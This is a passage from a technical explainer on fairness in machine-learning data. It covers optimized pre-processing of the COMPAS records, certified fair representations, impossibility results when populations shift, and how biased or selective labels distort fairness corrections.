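Calmon and colleagues applied the method to criminal records that the news organisation ProPublica published in its investigation of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The features were the severity of the charge, the number of previous crimes and age, each in two or three categories. The label was whether the person reoffended. Moving someone to a neighbouring category or erasing a reoffence carried a small penalty. Adding a reoffence, or moving someone's age or number of previous crimes by more than one category, carried a penalty of 10,000, which effectively ruled it out.

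An earlier version of the paper, *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017), reports the results for race and sex together, with ε at 0.1:

| Group | Recorded as reoffending before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Black men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |

The highest rate is now 1.1 times the lowest, exactly at the limit. The program achieved this mainly by changing men's records, and it erased almost a third of the reoffences recorded for Black men. Erasing them could correct the data if the police recorded those offences unfairly, or falsify it if the records were accurate. Calmon and colleagues say they show only that the treatment is technically feasible and do not comment on its social implications.

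The two limits can also conflict. When they halved the limit on changes to the records, the program found no solution once ε fell to about 0.2. A data producer may therefore have to accept more disparity or larger changes to people's records.

In the final version, Calmon and colleagues treated criminal records to reduce disparity by race and census data to reduce disparity by sex. They then trained logistic regression models and random forests (which combine many decision trees) on the treated data. The models' disparities came close to the chosen limits of 0.05 and 0.1. Simply removing race from the criminal records left much more disparity than the treatment did, although it hardly affected accuracy.

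The treatment reduced accuracy. On the criminal records, the loss was larger than with a competing method that learns a new encoding of the data. Calmon and colleagues suggest that the competing method did better because it could use any encoding, while theirs had to keep the original categories and limit the changes to each person's record. The differences were modest, however. For logistic regression, all the AUCs they plot, including those for untreated data, are roughly between 0.68 and 0.71 on the criminal records and between 0.76 and 0.82 on the census data.

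### What the optimized method needs from the operator

New people have no label yet, so the operator uses a second mapping that depends only on their group and features. It averages over the possible labels, weighting each by its probability. Because this mapping is also random, two people in the same group with identical records can be mapped to different inputs and receive different decisions.

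The guarantee also covers only models that use the protected attribute and closely reproduce the relationship between the treated features and labels. The method equalizes the labels, but the features may still reveal the group, so someone who uses the data to predict something else could produce a large disparity.

If the law forbids the model to use the protected attribute, the disparity limit carries over only if the treated label depends on the group solely through the treated features. This requirement makes the optimization problem non-convex, so the software may not find the best solution.

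Calmon and colleagues suggest a way around this. They keep the original relationship between features and labels and change only the features, so an operator can still use a finished classifier that was trained on untreated data. But this restriction may leave no solution that satisfies both limits.

The mapping also needs enough people in every combination of features, group and outcome. The criminal records have only 18 combinations of features, but four groups and two outcomes raise the total to 144. With more columns, many combinations would contain few people or none, and the limits might not hold for new applicants. Calmon and colleagues recommend merging categories in such cases, which makes the method workable but discards some detail that could distinguish applicants.

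## Guarantees for models that the data producer never sees

Repair and optimized pre-processing keep the original columns, so a treated record still lists an age or a test score. A data producer can go further and replace those columns with new ones. Zemel, Wu and colleagues proposed this in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), which started most of the later research on representations and is the source of the promise that any model a consumer builds from such data would be fair.

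### Prototypes

Zemel and colleagues describe each person by how much they resemble a small number of prototypes. A prototype is an invented record, such as a 45-year-old with a degree who works 50 hours a week. Each person gets a probability for each prototype, with higher probabilities for more similar ones. An applicant might get probabilities of 70% for prototype A, 20% for B and 10% for C, and these three numbers replace the original features.

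Training chooses the prototypes to minimize a weighted sum of three errors:

total error = a × parity error + b × reconstruction error + c × prediction error

The parity error compares the groups' average probabilities for each prototype and adds up the differences. It is zero when a random man and a random woman are equally likely to map to each prototype. The reconstruction error measures how far each person's original features are from an average of the prototypes, weighted by that person's probabilities. The prediction error measures how badly the probabilities predict a label that the producer already has. Without the last two terms, training could reach parity by giving everyone the same probabilities, which would make the data useless.

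Equal averages do not guarantee that a model will accept men and women at equal rates. With two prototypes, every man could be 50% A and 50% B, while half the women are 100% A and the other half 100% B. The averages would be 50% for both sexes, so the parity error would be zero, but a model that accepts only people with a 50–50 split would accept every man and no women. Equal averages would be enough if the producer drew one prototype at random for each person and released nothing else.

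### From the best guess to a certificate

A producer can guarantee something about every model only by comparing the groups' whole distributions. No model can have a parity difference above 1 minus twice the lowest balanced error rate that any predictor of group membership could achieve. Bob's test relied on the same limit. A proved upper limit of this kind is called a certificate.

A neural network usually gives each person a different list of numbers, and nobody can compute the best predictor from such lists. Many developers therefore use adversarial training. They train the encoder, the function that produces the representation, alongside a second network that predicts each person's group, and adjust the encoder until those predictions fail. As with Bob's test, a consumer's stronger model may still predict the group. *FARE* cites several studies in which adversarial training made representations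 look much fairer than they were.

Other early guarantees had different limitations. Some held only on average over all the samples a producer might have drawn, or only with unlimited data. One required the data to follow a mixture of normal distributions. Several covered only consumers who used a particular family of models, a condition the producer cannot enforce.

### Certificates from a few cells

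FARE makes the best guess easy to find by limiting what the representation can express. A decision tree sorts people into a fixed number of cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same record, made from the cell's median values and most common categories. One version for US income data had only six cells, one of which contained everyone over 24 who had at least a bachelor's degree and worked in management, business or science.

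A consumer who receives these records cannot distinguish two people in the same cell, and can only decide how often to accept each cell. With three cells, the worst case is easy to read off:

| Cell | Share of men | Share of women | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | Man |
| B | 30% | 30% | Either |
| C | 20% | 30% | Woman |

No model, including a neural network of any size, can produce a gap of more than 10 points from these records. The gap reaches 10 points when the model accepts cell A and rejects cell C, whatever it does with cell B.

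The tree-building method favors cells in which most people have the same label, because these help prediction, and cells with a balanced mix of groups, because these reveal less about group membership. The producer sets the relative weight of these two criteria.

These shares come from a sample, so the true ones may be different. The method therefore puts confidence limits on the overall sizes of the groups, the mix of groups in each cell and the size of each cell. It uses separate data for each, takes the less favourable end of every range and limits the total chance of error to 5%. More data narrows these ranges considerably. If 50 of the 100 people in a cell are men, a standard 95% interval for the true share runs from about 40% to 60%, but if 5,000 of 10,000 are men, it runs from about 49% to 51%.

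Having more cells preserves more information but leaves fewer people in each, which makes the certificate looser. The effect is visible in two of the settings that the researchers tried:

| Setting | Maximum number of cells | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on fairness | 3 | 73.5% | 0.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Emphasis on fairness | 50 | 77.7% | 0.4 points | 8.2 points |
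| Emphasis on accuracy | 3 | 78.6% | 8.1 points | 13.8 points |
| Emphasis on accuracy | 50 | 81.2% | 5.8 points | 30.3 points |

In the last row, the certificate allows a gap five times the measured one. This is partly because the certificate is statistically conservative, and partly because it covers models designed to discriminate, whereas the measured gap comes from a model trained to be accurate.

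The researchers tested one certificate on health records, comparing people above and below the age of 60. A small neural network trained on the representation had a gap of 26.2 points, below the certified limit of 39.1. They then trained 24 other models on the same representation, half to be accurate and half to discriminate as much as possible. All stayed below the limit, but some of the accurate ones were less fair than the original network, so a producer who had tested only that network would have underestimated how unfair other models could be.

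Still, a limit of 39 points is a weak guarantee. It would allow a model to select 60% of one group and 21% of the other. The limit was sometimes even higher when the researchers used representations of the health records for five predictions that the encoder had not been trained for. The measured gaps were at most 5 points, but the certified limit was 57 points for one prediction, 43 for another and 12 for the other three. Accuracy was lower with the tighter limits. For one of those three predictions, it was 63.0%, compared with 67.4% for a representation whose limit was 48 points.

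### Setting the limit in advance

FARE calculates a limit after producing a representation, whereas *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* lets the producer choose the limit and the confidence level first. The method designs a representation on one part of the data and tests it on another. If the test cannot show at the chosen confidence level that the gap is below the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found". It doesn't then try another design on the same test data, because after enough attempts one would pass by luck.

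The 2023 version limits the mutual information between the representation and the protected attribute, since a representation that carries little information about the group cannot produce a large gap. To keep the gap below 20 points with 90% confidence on the US census extract, the researchers had to keep the mutual information below 0.0044. This was far stricter than necessary, as the measured gaps were close to zero, and the predictions were relatively poor. For practical use, they allowed mutual information of up to 0.32 on the same data, even though they now wanted gaps below 8 points. The gaps usually stayed below 8 points, but without a formal guarantee.

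Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, replaced the mutual information test with a direct one. They train a model on the design data to predict group membership, then measure the parity difference of its predictions on the test data. They prove that the parity difference of any yes-or-no prediction equals its absolute covariance with group membership, divided by the variance of group membership. Training the model to maximize this covariance therefore searches for the largest parity difference.

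In experiments on three datasets, with limits as low as 4 points, they trained each method 20 times on different samples. Their method returned a representation at least 90% of the time, and the gap stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time, as intended. FARE also kept gaps low, but its certified limits were often several times higher than the target. Twenty runs are not many for checking a 10% failure rate. A method that failed 20% of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of failing no more than twice in 20 runs. The result is more convincing because it held across datasets and limits.

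The tighter limits also depend on a stronger assumption, because the proof requires the best possible predictor of the group, which Luo and colleagues approximate with a trained model. If a consumer has a better predictor, the gap could exceed the limit. Adversarial training has the same weakness, although Luo and colleagues train their predictor separately and test it on fresh data. They also considered theoretical limits that don't need such a predictor, but found them too loose to be practical. A producer currently has to choose between a loose limit that holds for every model and a tighter one that depends on how good the predictor is.

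A confidence level of 90% means that the procedure has at most a 10% chance of producing a representation that breaks the limit. It doesn't mean that nine out of ten consumers will have fair models, because all the consumers of a faulty representation would be exposed to the problem at once.

### When the population changes

All these certificates describe the population from which the producer's data came. *Impossibility results for fair representations* proves that the producer cannot do without this restriction. The argument has three premises:

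1. The representation lets a model accept some people and reject others.
2. There are people from both groups.
3. The model may be used on any population made up of these people, in any proportions.

Given the first two premises, any model that treats people differently must accept someone from one group and reject someone from the other. Under the third, the model could be applied to a population in which half the people are like the first person and half are like the second. It would then accept everyone from one group and nobody from the other. A representation can therefore guarantee parity in every population only if it makes everybody look identical, which makes it useless for prediction.

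That population is extreme, but ordinary changes can also do harm. Say a representation has two cells, and a company accepts everyone in cell A:

| Population | Women in cell A | Men in cell A | Gap if the company accepts cell A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| New applicants | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

On the original data, the certified limit would be zero, apart from the allowance for sampling error. The representation and the company's rule are still the same. The company may simply have advertised a different job, which attracted different women and men.

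A small change does limited damage. In the example, the women's share moved by 30 points and the men's by 10, which together make up the 40-point gap. In general, the gap cannot exceed the certified limit plus the total variation distance that each group's distribution has moved. If each group moves by 3 points, a limit of 10 points becomes 16. When there are only a few cells, anyone who knows the new applicants' groups can check how far each group has moved by counting its members in each cell.

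A change in the relative size of the groups does not break a parity certificate by itself. *Impossibility results for fair representations* gives the example of a training set with 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, and a bank branch with 80 applicants from the first and 37 from the second. If half of each group is still in cell A, accepting that cell still accepts half of each group. The certificate can fail when the mix of people within each group changes. Even without such a change, a branch this small could see a large gap in acceptance rates by chance.

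### Equalized odds and a second task

A parity certificate says nothing about equalized odds, even if the population stays the same. Suppose half the men and half the women in a dataset would repay a loan, and the representation has these two cells:

| Cell | Men in the cell | Women in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| A | All who would repay | All who would not repay |
| B | All who would not repay | All who would repay |

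Each cell contains half of each group, so no model can produce a parity difference. But a bank that lends only to cell A would lend to every man who would repay and to none of the women who would. Its true positive rate would be 100% for men and 0% for women, and its false positive rate would be the reverse. Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) also point out in *Fair Representation* that a representation with no group information overall can still be maximally unfair among people with the same label.

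A producer who has the labels can prevent this by certifying people with favourable and unfavourable labels separately, and *FARE* shows how. But labels belong to a particular task, and a representation is supposed to serve many. *Impossibility results for fair representations* considers two tasks in the same population and proves that these four conditions cannot all hold:

1. The two tasks have different labels for at least some people.
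2. In at least one task, the groups have different rates of favourable labels.
3. The representation allows perfect predictions for both tasks.
4. Every model that uses the representation satisfies equalized odds for both tasks.

To see why, suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women would repay a loan, and that half of each sex would make an insurance claim. If the representation allows perfect predictions, some model can select exactly the people who would repay. An insurer could use that model's output to predict claims. Equalized odds would require the model to select equal shares of the men and women who would claim, and equal shares of the men and women who wouldn't. Because half of each sex would claim, the model would then have to select the same share of men and women overall. But it selects 60% of men and 40% of women, so it violates equalized odds. The full proof also covers cases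 where rates differ between groups on both tasks, by using each task's perfect model on the other task.

This result rules out protection against a consumer who uses a model for the wrong purpose, deliberately or carelessly. An honest consumer may still be fair. One who predicts their own label perfectly satisfies equalized odds, because the model makes no mistakes. Real data rarely allow perfect predictions, and the paper leaves the trade-offs for imperfect ones to future work.

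Shen and colleagues studied imperfect predictions and describe their results as a complement to the impossibility results. They measure how easily someone could guess the group, and predict the label, from the representation. They then use linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the largest possible violation of equalized odds given these two numbers and the groups' rates of favourable labels. The violation is zero if the group is impossible to guess and the label is perfectly predictable, and small departures from this ideal can cause only small violations. In the loan example, half the people in each cell would repay, so the representation is useless for predicting repayment and the guarantee does not help.

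They consider this acceptable because nobody is likely to use a model that cannot predict its label. That is reasonable for a consumer who wants accuracy, but someone who wants to discriminate can do so with an inaccurate model.

The two aims also conflict whenever the groups have different rates of favourable labels. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of men and women, where 80% of the men and 40% of the women would succeed in a job. If the representation contains no group information, every model must select men and women at the same rate. The best model selects 40% of each group, which includes all the women who would succeed and half of the men who would. It rejects everyone who would fail but finds only two thirds of those who would succeed. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, is about 83%, and no training method can improve on that.

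### How stable a population has to be

The usual reply to the impossibility results is that certificates were meant only for a known, stable population. *Impossibility results for fair representations* accepts that parity is achievable for such a population but doubts that such populations are common, since applicants differ between universities, loan types, branches and years.

The assumption is most realistic when consumers make decisions about exactly the people in the released file. For example, a health insurer might give a contractor treated records of all its current members and ask which of them to invite to a prevention programme. The insurer can count the people in each cell, so there is no sampling error. The assumption fails if the contractor considers only members who volunteer, because the men and women who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

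A credit bureau that serves a large and steady pool of borrowers is in a weaker but still reasonable position, especially if it recalculates its certificates regularly. Even a year can matter, though. *FARE* tested an encoder trained on Californian census data from 2015, and the results were somewhat worse on data from 2016 than on unseen data from 2015. In recruitment the assumption is usually implausible, since a warehouse job and a legal job attract different people.

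Luo and colleagues note that changes in the labels alone do not affect a parity certificate. If fewer borrowers repay because of a recession, but the same kinds of people apply for loans, the limit still holds. A certificate for equalized odds would need to be recalculated.

### Preparing data for a single task

A representation safe for every model has to hide group information that most models would never use. A file of loan applicants might include height, which reveals a lot about sex and presumably very little about repayment. A general method must disguise height and anything related to it, and may lose useful information as a result. Sohn and colleagues therefore prepare the data for one label that the producer chooses in advance, rather than for every task.

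They justify this with the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi correlation, which is the highest correlation that any function of the features can have with any function of the protected attribute. It is zero only if the features and the protected attribute are independent. A model's prediction is a function of the features, so its correlation with the protected attribute cannot be higher than that of the features. Making the predictions fair is therefore a weaker requirement than making all the features fair, and leaves more of the data intact.

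Their method trains an ordinary model and a pre-processing function together. The model aims only to predict the treated labels accurately. The function changes the features, and sometimes the labels, to minimize:

the model's prediction error + λ × correlation between its predictions and the protected attribute

The producer limits how much the features and labels may change, and λ sets the weight given to fairness. The model's own objective doesn't include fairness, so the model represents a consumer who has never considered it. The function must change the data enough to make even that model fairer.

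Consumers may use other models, so Sohn and colleagues ask when the improvement carries over. They assume that the producer's model is flexible enough to imitate any model a consumer might choose, which is plausible for a large neural network and a simpler consumer model. They also assume that predictions change gradually as the features change, and that consumers aim for accuracy on the treated data. A consumer's model is then certain to be no less fair than it would have been on the original data if the improvement in the producer's model is at least the sum of these amounts:

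- how much less fair the producer's model was than the consumer's on the original data;
- how far the producer's predictions are from the treated labels;
- how far the consumer's predictions are from the treated labels;
- a term that grows with the permitted changes to the data and with the accuracy advantage of the producer's model on the original data, divided by λ.

The second and third amounts matter because two models that both predict the treated labels closely must make similar predictions, and therefore have similar disparities. If either model is inaccurate, their predictions and disparities can differ more.

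This guarantee is much weaker than a certificate. It ensures that fairness doesn't get worse, but sets no fixed limit on the remaining disparity. It doesn't cover a consumer who wants to discriminate or who predicts a different label. The producer also can't confirm in advance that the condition is met, because it depends on the accuracy of the consumer's model.

Changing the labels can help when the outcome is hard to predict. With the original labels, making predictions less dependent on the group tends to make them less accurate. If the function may also change the labels, the new ones can be both less dependent on the group and easier to predict, so the producer's and consumers' models are more likely to agree. However, the models then predict the real outcomes less accurately. Sohn and colleagues recommend keeping the original labels if they are already easy to predict.

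The assumption about gradual change excludes some popular models, such as decision trees, which can change their answers abruptly when a feature crosses a threshold. In experiments, accuracy and fairness were generally more consistent across the consumers' models when the researchers left out one that combined many trees. The theory still applies if consumers create new features from the treated ones, provided the producer's model is flexible enough to imitate the result, but not if they add data from elsewhere.

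Methods that focus on one task also need a stable population. Sohn and colleagues assume that new cases come from the same population as the training data and pass through the same pre-processing function. Like repair, that function requires each new person's protected attribute.

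## When the records themselves are wrong

All the methods described so far start from the recorded labels and the people in the dataset. But two organisations can have identical records that need opposite treatments, because the records were produced in different ways.

### Three histories of the same data

Suppose a company has files on 1,000 men and 1,000 women who completed a trial period. The files list 400 of the men and 200 of the women as successful, so the recorded success rates are 40% and 20%. The men's files are accurate, but there are at least three ways the women's figures could have arisen:

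| What happened | Women who took part | Women who succeeded | Women's true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers recorded half of the successful women as failures | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| The records are right | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| The company lost the files of 333 successful women | 1,333 | 533 | 40% |

Reweighing uses only the recorded totals, so it produces the same weights in all three cases. A successful woman gets a weight of 1.5 and a successful man 0.75, and the weighted success rate becomes 30% for both sexes. The women's true rate isn't 30% in any of the cases.

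If managers mislabelled women, the company should re-examine the recorded failures. A quarter of the 800 are wrong, so even a random check of 100 files would probably reveal the problem. If files are missing, the company should look for them, or weight each remaining successful woman's file by 2.67 so that it also represents the missing ones.

If the records are right, the labels need no correction, and the company should ask why women succeed less often. It may still want equal selection rates, or the law may require equal treatment, but that is a policy decision rather than a correction to the data. Kamiran and Calders give the example of car insurance, where men had more accidents, but the European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less.

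In one of Kamiran and Calders's examples, a survey sends different researchers to hospitals in different regions to judge whether patients are anxious. If one researcher diagnoses anxiety more readily, patients in that region will seem more anxious. Removing the gap between regions, they explain, assumes that it is more likely to come from different labelling than from a real difference between the patients.

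Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, train an ordinary model and compare how well it separates favourable from unfavourable labels in each group. If some women were randomly mislabelled, the model should do this less well for women, because equally capable women appear under both labels. A poor result for women is a reason to check the files, but it doesn't prove that they are wrong, because women's success may be harder to predict from the features the company recorded.

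### Accurate labels for the wrong thing

Sometimes every label is accurate but measures something other than what the user cares about. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients whose risk scores from the algorithm were above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra help.

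At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

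The algorithm didn't use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons such as difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

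A parity measure would have wrongly suggested that the algorithm favoured Black patients, who made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those it selected. Reweighing the cost labels to equalize selection rates would have reduced their share of those selected. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that cost would also have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure.

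To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on different labels and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
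| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Avoidable cost means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but had a much smaller effect on how well the models identified expensive or sick patients.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. With the same features and training process, a new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

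Changing the training data worked here, but it depended on knowing what the model predicted. The researchers had access to the algorithm's inputs, outputs and objective, and they describe this access as unusual. The manufacturer also had to be willing to retrain the model.

### Outcomes known only for the people accepted

A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had long studied a similar one under the name verification bias. Medical researchers can misjudge a test's accuracy if only some patients have the examination that settles the diagnosis.

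Selective labels can reverse the apparent direction of discrimination. Suppose a bank lends to women only if their applications are unusually strong, and 95% of its female borrowers repay, compared with 85% of its male borrowers. In the repayment records, women appear to be the advantaged group. Reweighing would reduce the weight of women who repaid, penalising women because the bank had held them to a higher standard.

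The bank can still compare approval rates for men and women, because demographic parity doesn't depend on whether applicants repay, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out. Comparing error rates is harder, because nobody knows which rejected applicants would have repaid. The same paper considers using a model to fill in these unknown outcomes, but such a model learns from accepted applicants, so it is least reliable for people unlike anyone the bank has accepted. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent the accuracy and fairness of lending algorithms for all applicants.

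Retraining can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a model that accepts only people with a certain feature, all of whom turn out well. Retraining on those people pushes the model to the most extreme setting allowed, because the data never include a counterexample.

Missing outcomes can outnumber known ones. Mansouri's *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications made to the lender LendingClub in 2012, of which only 53,367 had a known repayment outcome. Another 180,903 had recorded credit scores below 660, and none of those applicants received a loan.

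Mansouri calculates the range of results that the hidden outcomes allow, instead of filling in each missing outcome. The user sets a limit, Γ (gamma), on how far the odds of an outcome may differ between observed and hidden people with the same features. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose a bank lends to 400 of 1,000 otherwise similar women, and 80% of them repay, so the odds of repayment are 4 to 1. If Γ is 2, the odds for the other 600 lie between 2 to 1 and 8 to 1, so between 67% and 89% of them would have repaid. The repayment rate for all 1,000 is then between 72% and 85%.

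The right value of Γ can't be determined from the data, so someone has to justify it from other knowledge. The choice of population can also change which model looks best. Mansouri compared three models by their average error on the worst-predicted 5% of people. A model that gave extra weight to defaults did best on accepted borrowers but worst on all applicants. This happened even with Γ at 1, which assumes that hidden and observed people with the same features have the same outcomes. The figures for all applicants are estimates, since they extend the pattern among borrowers to people the lender never accepted.

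### When a correction recovers the truth

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) ask when a model trained on biased records can match the best model for the true outcomes. They assume that the two groups' true rates of favourable outcomes are equal, that the best possible rule makes mistakes equally often in each group, and that only the disadvantaged group's records are wrong. Successful members of that group may be randomly left out or randomly recorded as failures.

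The company whose managers mislabelled half of the successful women fits these assumptions. Suppose the features identify the 400 successful women perfectly. A rule that accepts exactly those women contradicts 200 records, because managers listed 200 of them as failures. A rule that rejects every woman also contradicts 200 records, those of the successful women who were labelled correctly. If managers had mislabelled one more successful woman, rejecting every woman would contradict fewer records than accepting the 400, so ordinary training would produce the rule that rejects them all.

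Blum and Stangl show that a fairness constraint called equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups, can prevent this. The right rule satisfies the constraint even on the biased records, because it accepts everyone recorded as successful in both groups. A model that rejected every woman would also have to reject every man, which would add 400 mistakes, so training returns to the right rule.

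Other corrections succeed less often. Reweighting here means giving extra weight to the disadvantaged group's recorded successes until its success rate matches the other group's:

| Correction | Successful people missing | Successful people mislabelled | Both, and unsuccessful people missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Can recover the best rule | Can recover the best rule | Can recover the best rule |
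| Equalized odds | Can recover the best rule | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers the best rule | Recovers the best rule | Can fail |

Equalized odds fails when successful women are mislabelled as failures, because it also requires equal false positive rates. The right rule accepts 200 of the 800 women recorded as failures and none of the men recorded as failures, so it violates the constraint. Demographic parity fails when successful women are missing from the files. The right rule would then accept 40% of the men in the files but only 20% of the women, and equalizing these rates would mean accepting women who failed or rejecting men who succeeded.

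Reweighting can fail when two errors cancel out in the totals. Suppose 100 of 400 women succeeded, the same 25% as among men. Managers recorded 50 of the successful women as failures, and the company lost the files of 200 women who had actually failed. The remaining 200 files include 50 recorded successes, still 25%. The parity difference is zero, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the successful women are mislabelled, and a model that rejected every woman would make no more mistakes on the records than one that correctly identified every successful woman.

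Equal opportunity can recover the best rule in all three situations. Given unlimited data, it does so for any amount of these biases if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time. It can fail if the true success rates differ or if the errors aren't random. For example, if managers mislabelled mainly the most promising women, the constraint could exclude the best rule. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extends the result to any data distribution if the best rule is fair and robust and the biases meet certain conditions.

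Equal opportunity is a constraint on training, so a data producer can't impose it. The producer can only supply weights for the training examples, which work in fewer situations.

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, prove that weights can be enough under a different assumption about the bias. They suppose that the true labels satisfy the chosen definition of fairness, and that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as their amount of bias allows. For demographic parity, this means that the bias multiplies everyone's odds of a favourable label by a factor that depends only on their group. The two theories can disagree about the same woman:

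| Woman's true chance of success | Recorded chance if managers mislabel half of successful women | Recorded chance if bias divides her odds by three |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | 75% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |

Random mislabelling hurts strong candidates most, while dividing the odds hurts candidates in the middle more. A correction designed for one pattern would give wrong results for many women affected by the other.

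Jiang and Nachum prove that, under their assumption, training on suitably weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, apart from a change in how often different kinds of people appear. They find the weights by training a model, measuring its disparity, adjusting the weights and retraining until the disparity is close to zero. This recovers the true labels only if those labels were fair by the chosen definition. If the company's records are right and women really succeed less often, the procedure will introduce an error.

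### Why a good correction can look inaccurate

The rule that accepts the 400 successful women makes no errors, but it scores 80% when checked against the women's biased records. Any test that uses the recorded labels as the correct answers will give a model a lower score for not repeating the managers' mistakes.

Two of Jiang and Nachum's experiments show how much the choice of test labels matters. On the US census extract, their weights almost eliminated the disparity but raised the error rate, measured on the recorded labels, from 14.15% to 16.51%. In the other experiment, they changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images of handwritten digits to "2". When tested on correct labels, an ordinary model was right 88.18% of the time and the corrected one 96.16%, close to the 97.85% of a model trained on the true labels. However, the researchers gave the correction method the information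 that 10% of the digits should be twos.

Wrong labels also distort measures of fairness. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline objects in pictures, after corrupting some of the training outlines for one group. In a set of face images, raising the level of corruption from 50% to 75% widened the accuracy gap between groups from 5.5% to 17.0%, measured against the clean outlines. Measured against the corrupted outlines, the gap shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the model was getting fairer.

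Ferrara cites work by Wick and colleagues to argue that recognising biased labels helps to resolve an illusory conflict between fairness and accuracy. That is right for the mislabelled women, but not every loss of accuracy is harmless. On the data about crime in American communities, Jiang and Nachum's correction raised the error rate from 11.62% to 30.06%. Some of the increase may be disagreement with biased crime figures, but the experiment can't show how much.

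The usual test data make this harder to settle. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias Begins with Data* that the census extract, the COMPAS records and the German credit data contain noise and, in some cases, severe coding mistakes. The best check is a small random sample with independently verified labels.

### What more data can fix

More records reduce random error but don't correct wrong labels. If 40% of women succeed but managers mislabel half of the successful ones, the women's recorded success rate will approach 20% as records are added.

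Ceccon and colleagues compared missing people with wrong labels by damaging the training data and testing on undamaged records. In the US census extract, they measured the gap between men's and women's true positive rates:

| Change to the training data | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 8 points |
| Remove 80% of the women | 9 points |
| Remove all the women | 21 points |
| Change 20% of women's high-income labels to low | 21 points |

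Mislabelling a fifth of high-income women did as much harm as removing every woman. In six of eight comparisons with this much mislabelling, leaving the disadvantaged group out entirely produced a smaller gap than mislabelling did, although most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

Companies still have reason to collect data about women. Ceccon and colleagues removed people at random, so those who remained were still typical of their group, which wouldn't be true if mainly the successful ones were missing. Removing all the women from the chest X-ray data did increase the gap significantly, from 1 point to 6, and the smile detector that failed on women needed more pictures of them.

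Wrong labels did the most harm when the other features revealed which group a person belonged to. If those features are strong proxies for gender, a model can learn to give women lower scores. In the COMPAS records, the proxies for race are weak, so a model can't easily separate the groups and the false labels lower its predictions for everyone. Even changing all of Black defendants' favourable labels had no significant effect on the gap between groups in those records.

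When labels are selective, it is most useful to collect the missing outcomes. In Mansouri's simulations, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 records narrowed the average range of possible errors from 0.614 to 0.147, but adding more records of the same kind could never have brought it below about 0.095. In another test, Mansouri hid just over half of the known repayment outcomes, then revealed about 16% of the hidden ones. Revealing the cases that mattered most removed a median of 61% of the remaining uncertainty, compared with 16% when the cases were chosen at random.

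That works when someone can look up the outcomes. A person who never received a loan has no repayment record, so the bank would have to experiment, for instance by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse.

### Missing and guessed protected attributes

Most of these corrections also require data on which group each person belongs to. Obermeyer and colleagues could use patients' self-reported race from hospital records. Many companies have no such records and would have to guess group membership from names, addresses or other features.

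Wrong guesses can hide a disparity. Suppose the company has to guess the sex of its 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and is right for 80% of each, whether or not they succeeded. The 20-point gap in recorded success then appears to be 12 points, because each guessed group contains some members of the other. Reweighing by guessed sex would remove the apparent gap but leave a real one of about 13 points.

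Guesses can also exaggerate a disparity if the errors are related to the outcome. In the table of ten job applicants, the best guess from job type was that anyone who applied for a job in education was a woman. None of the three people guessed to be women got a job, while six of the other seven did. The gap in hiring rates between the guessed groups is 86 percentage points, while the real gap between men and women is 40.

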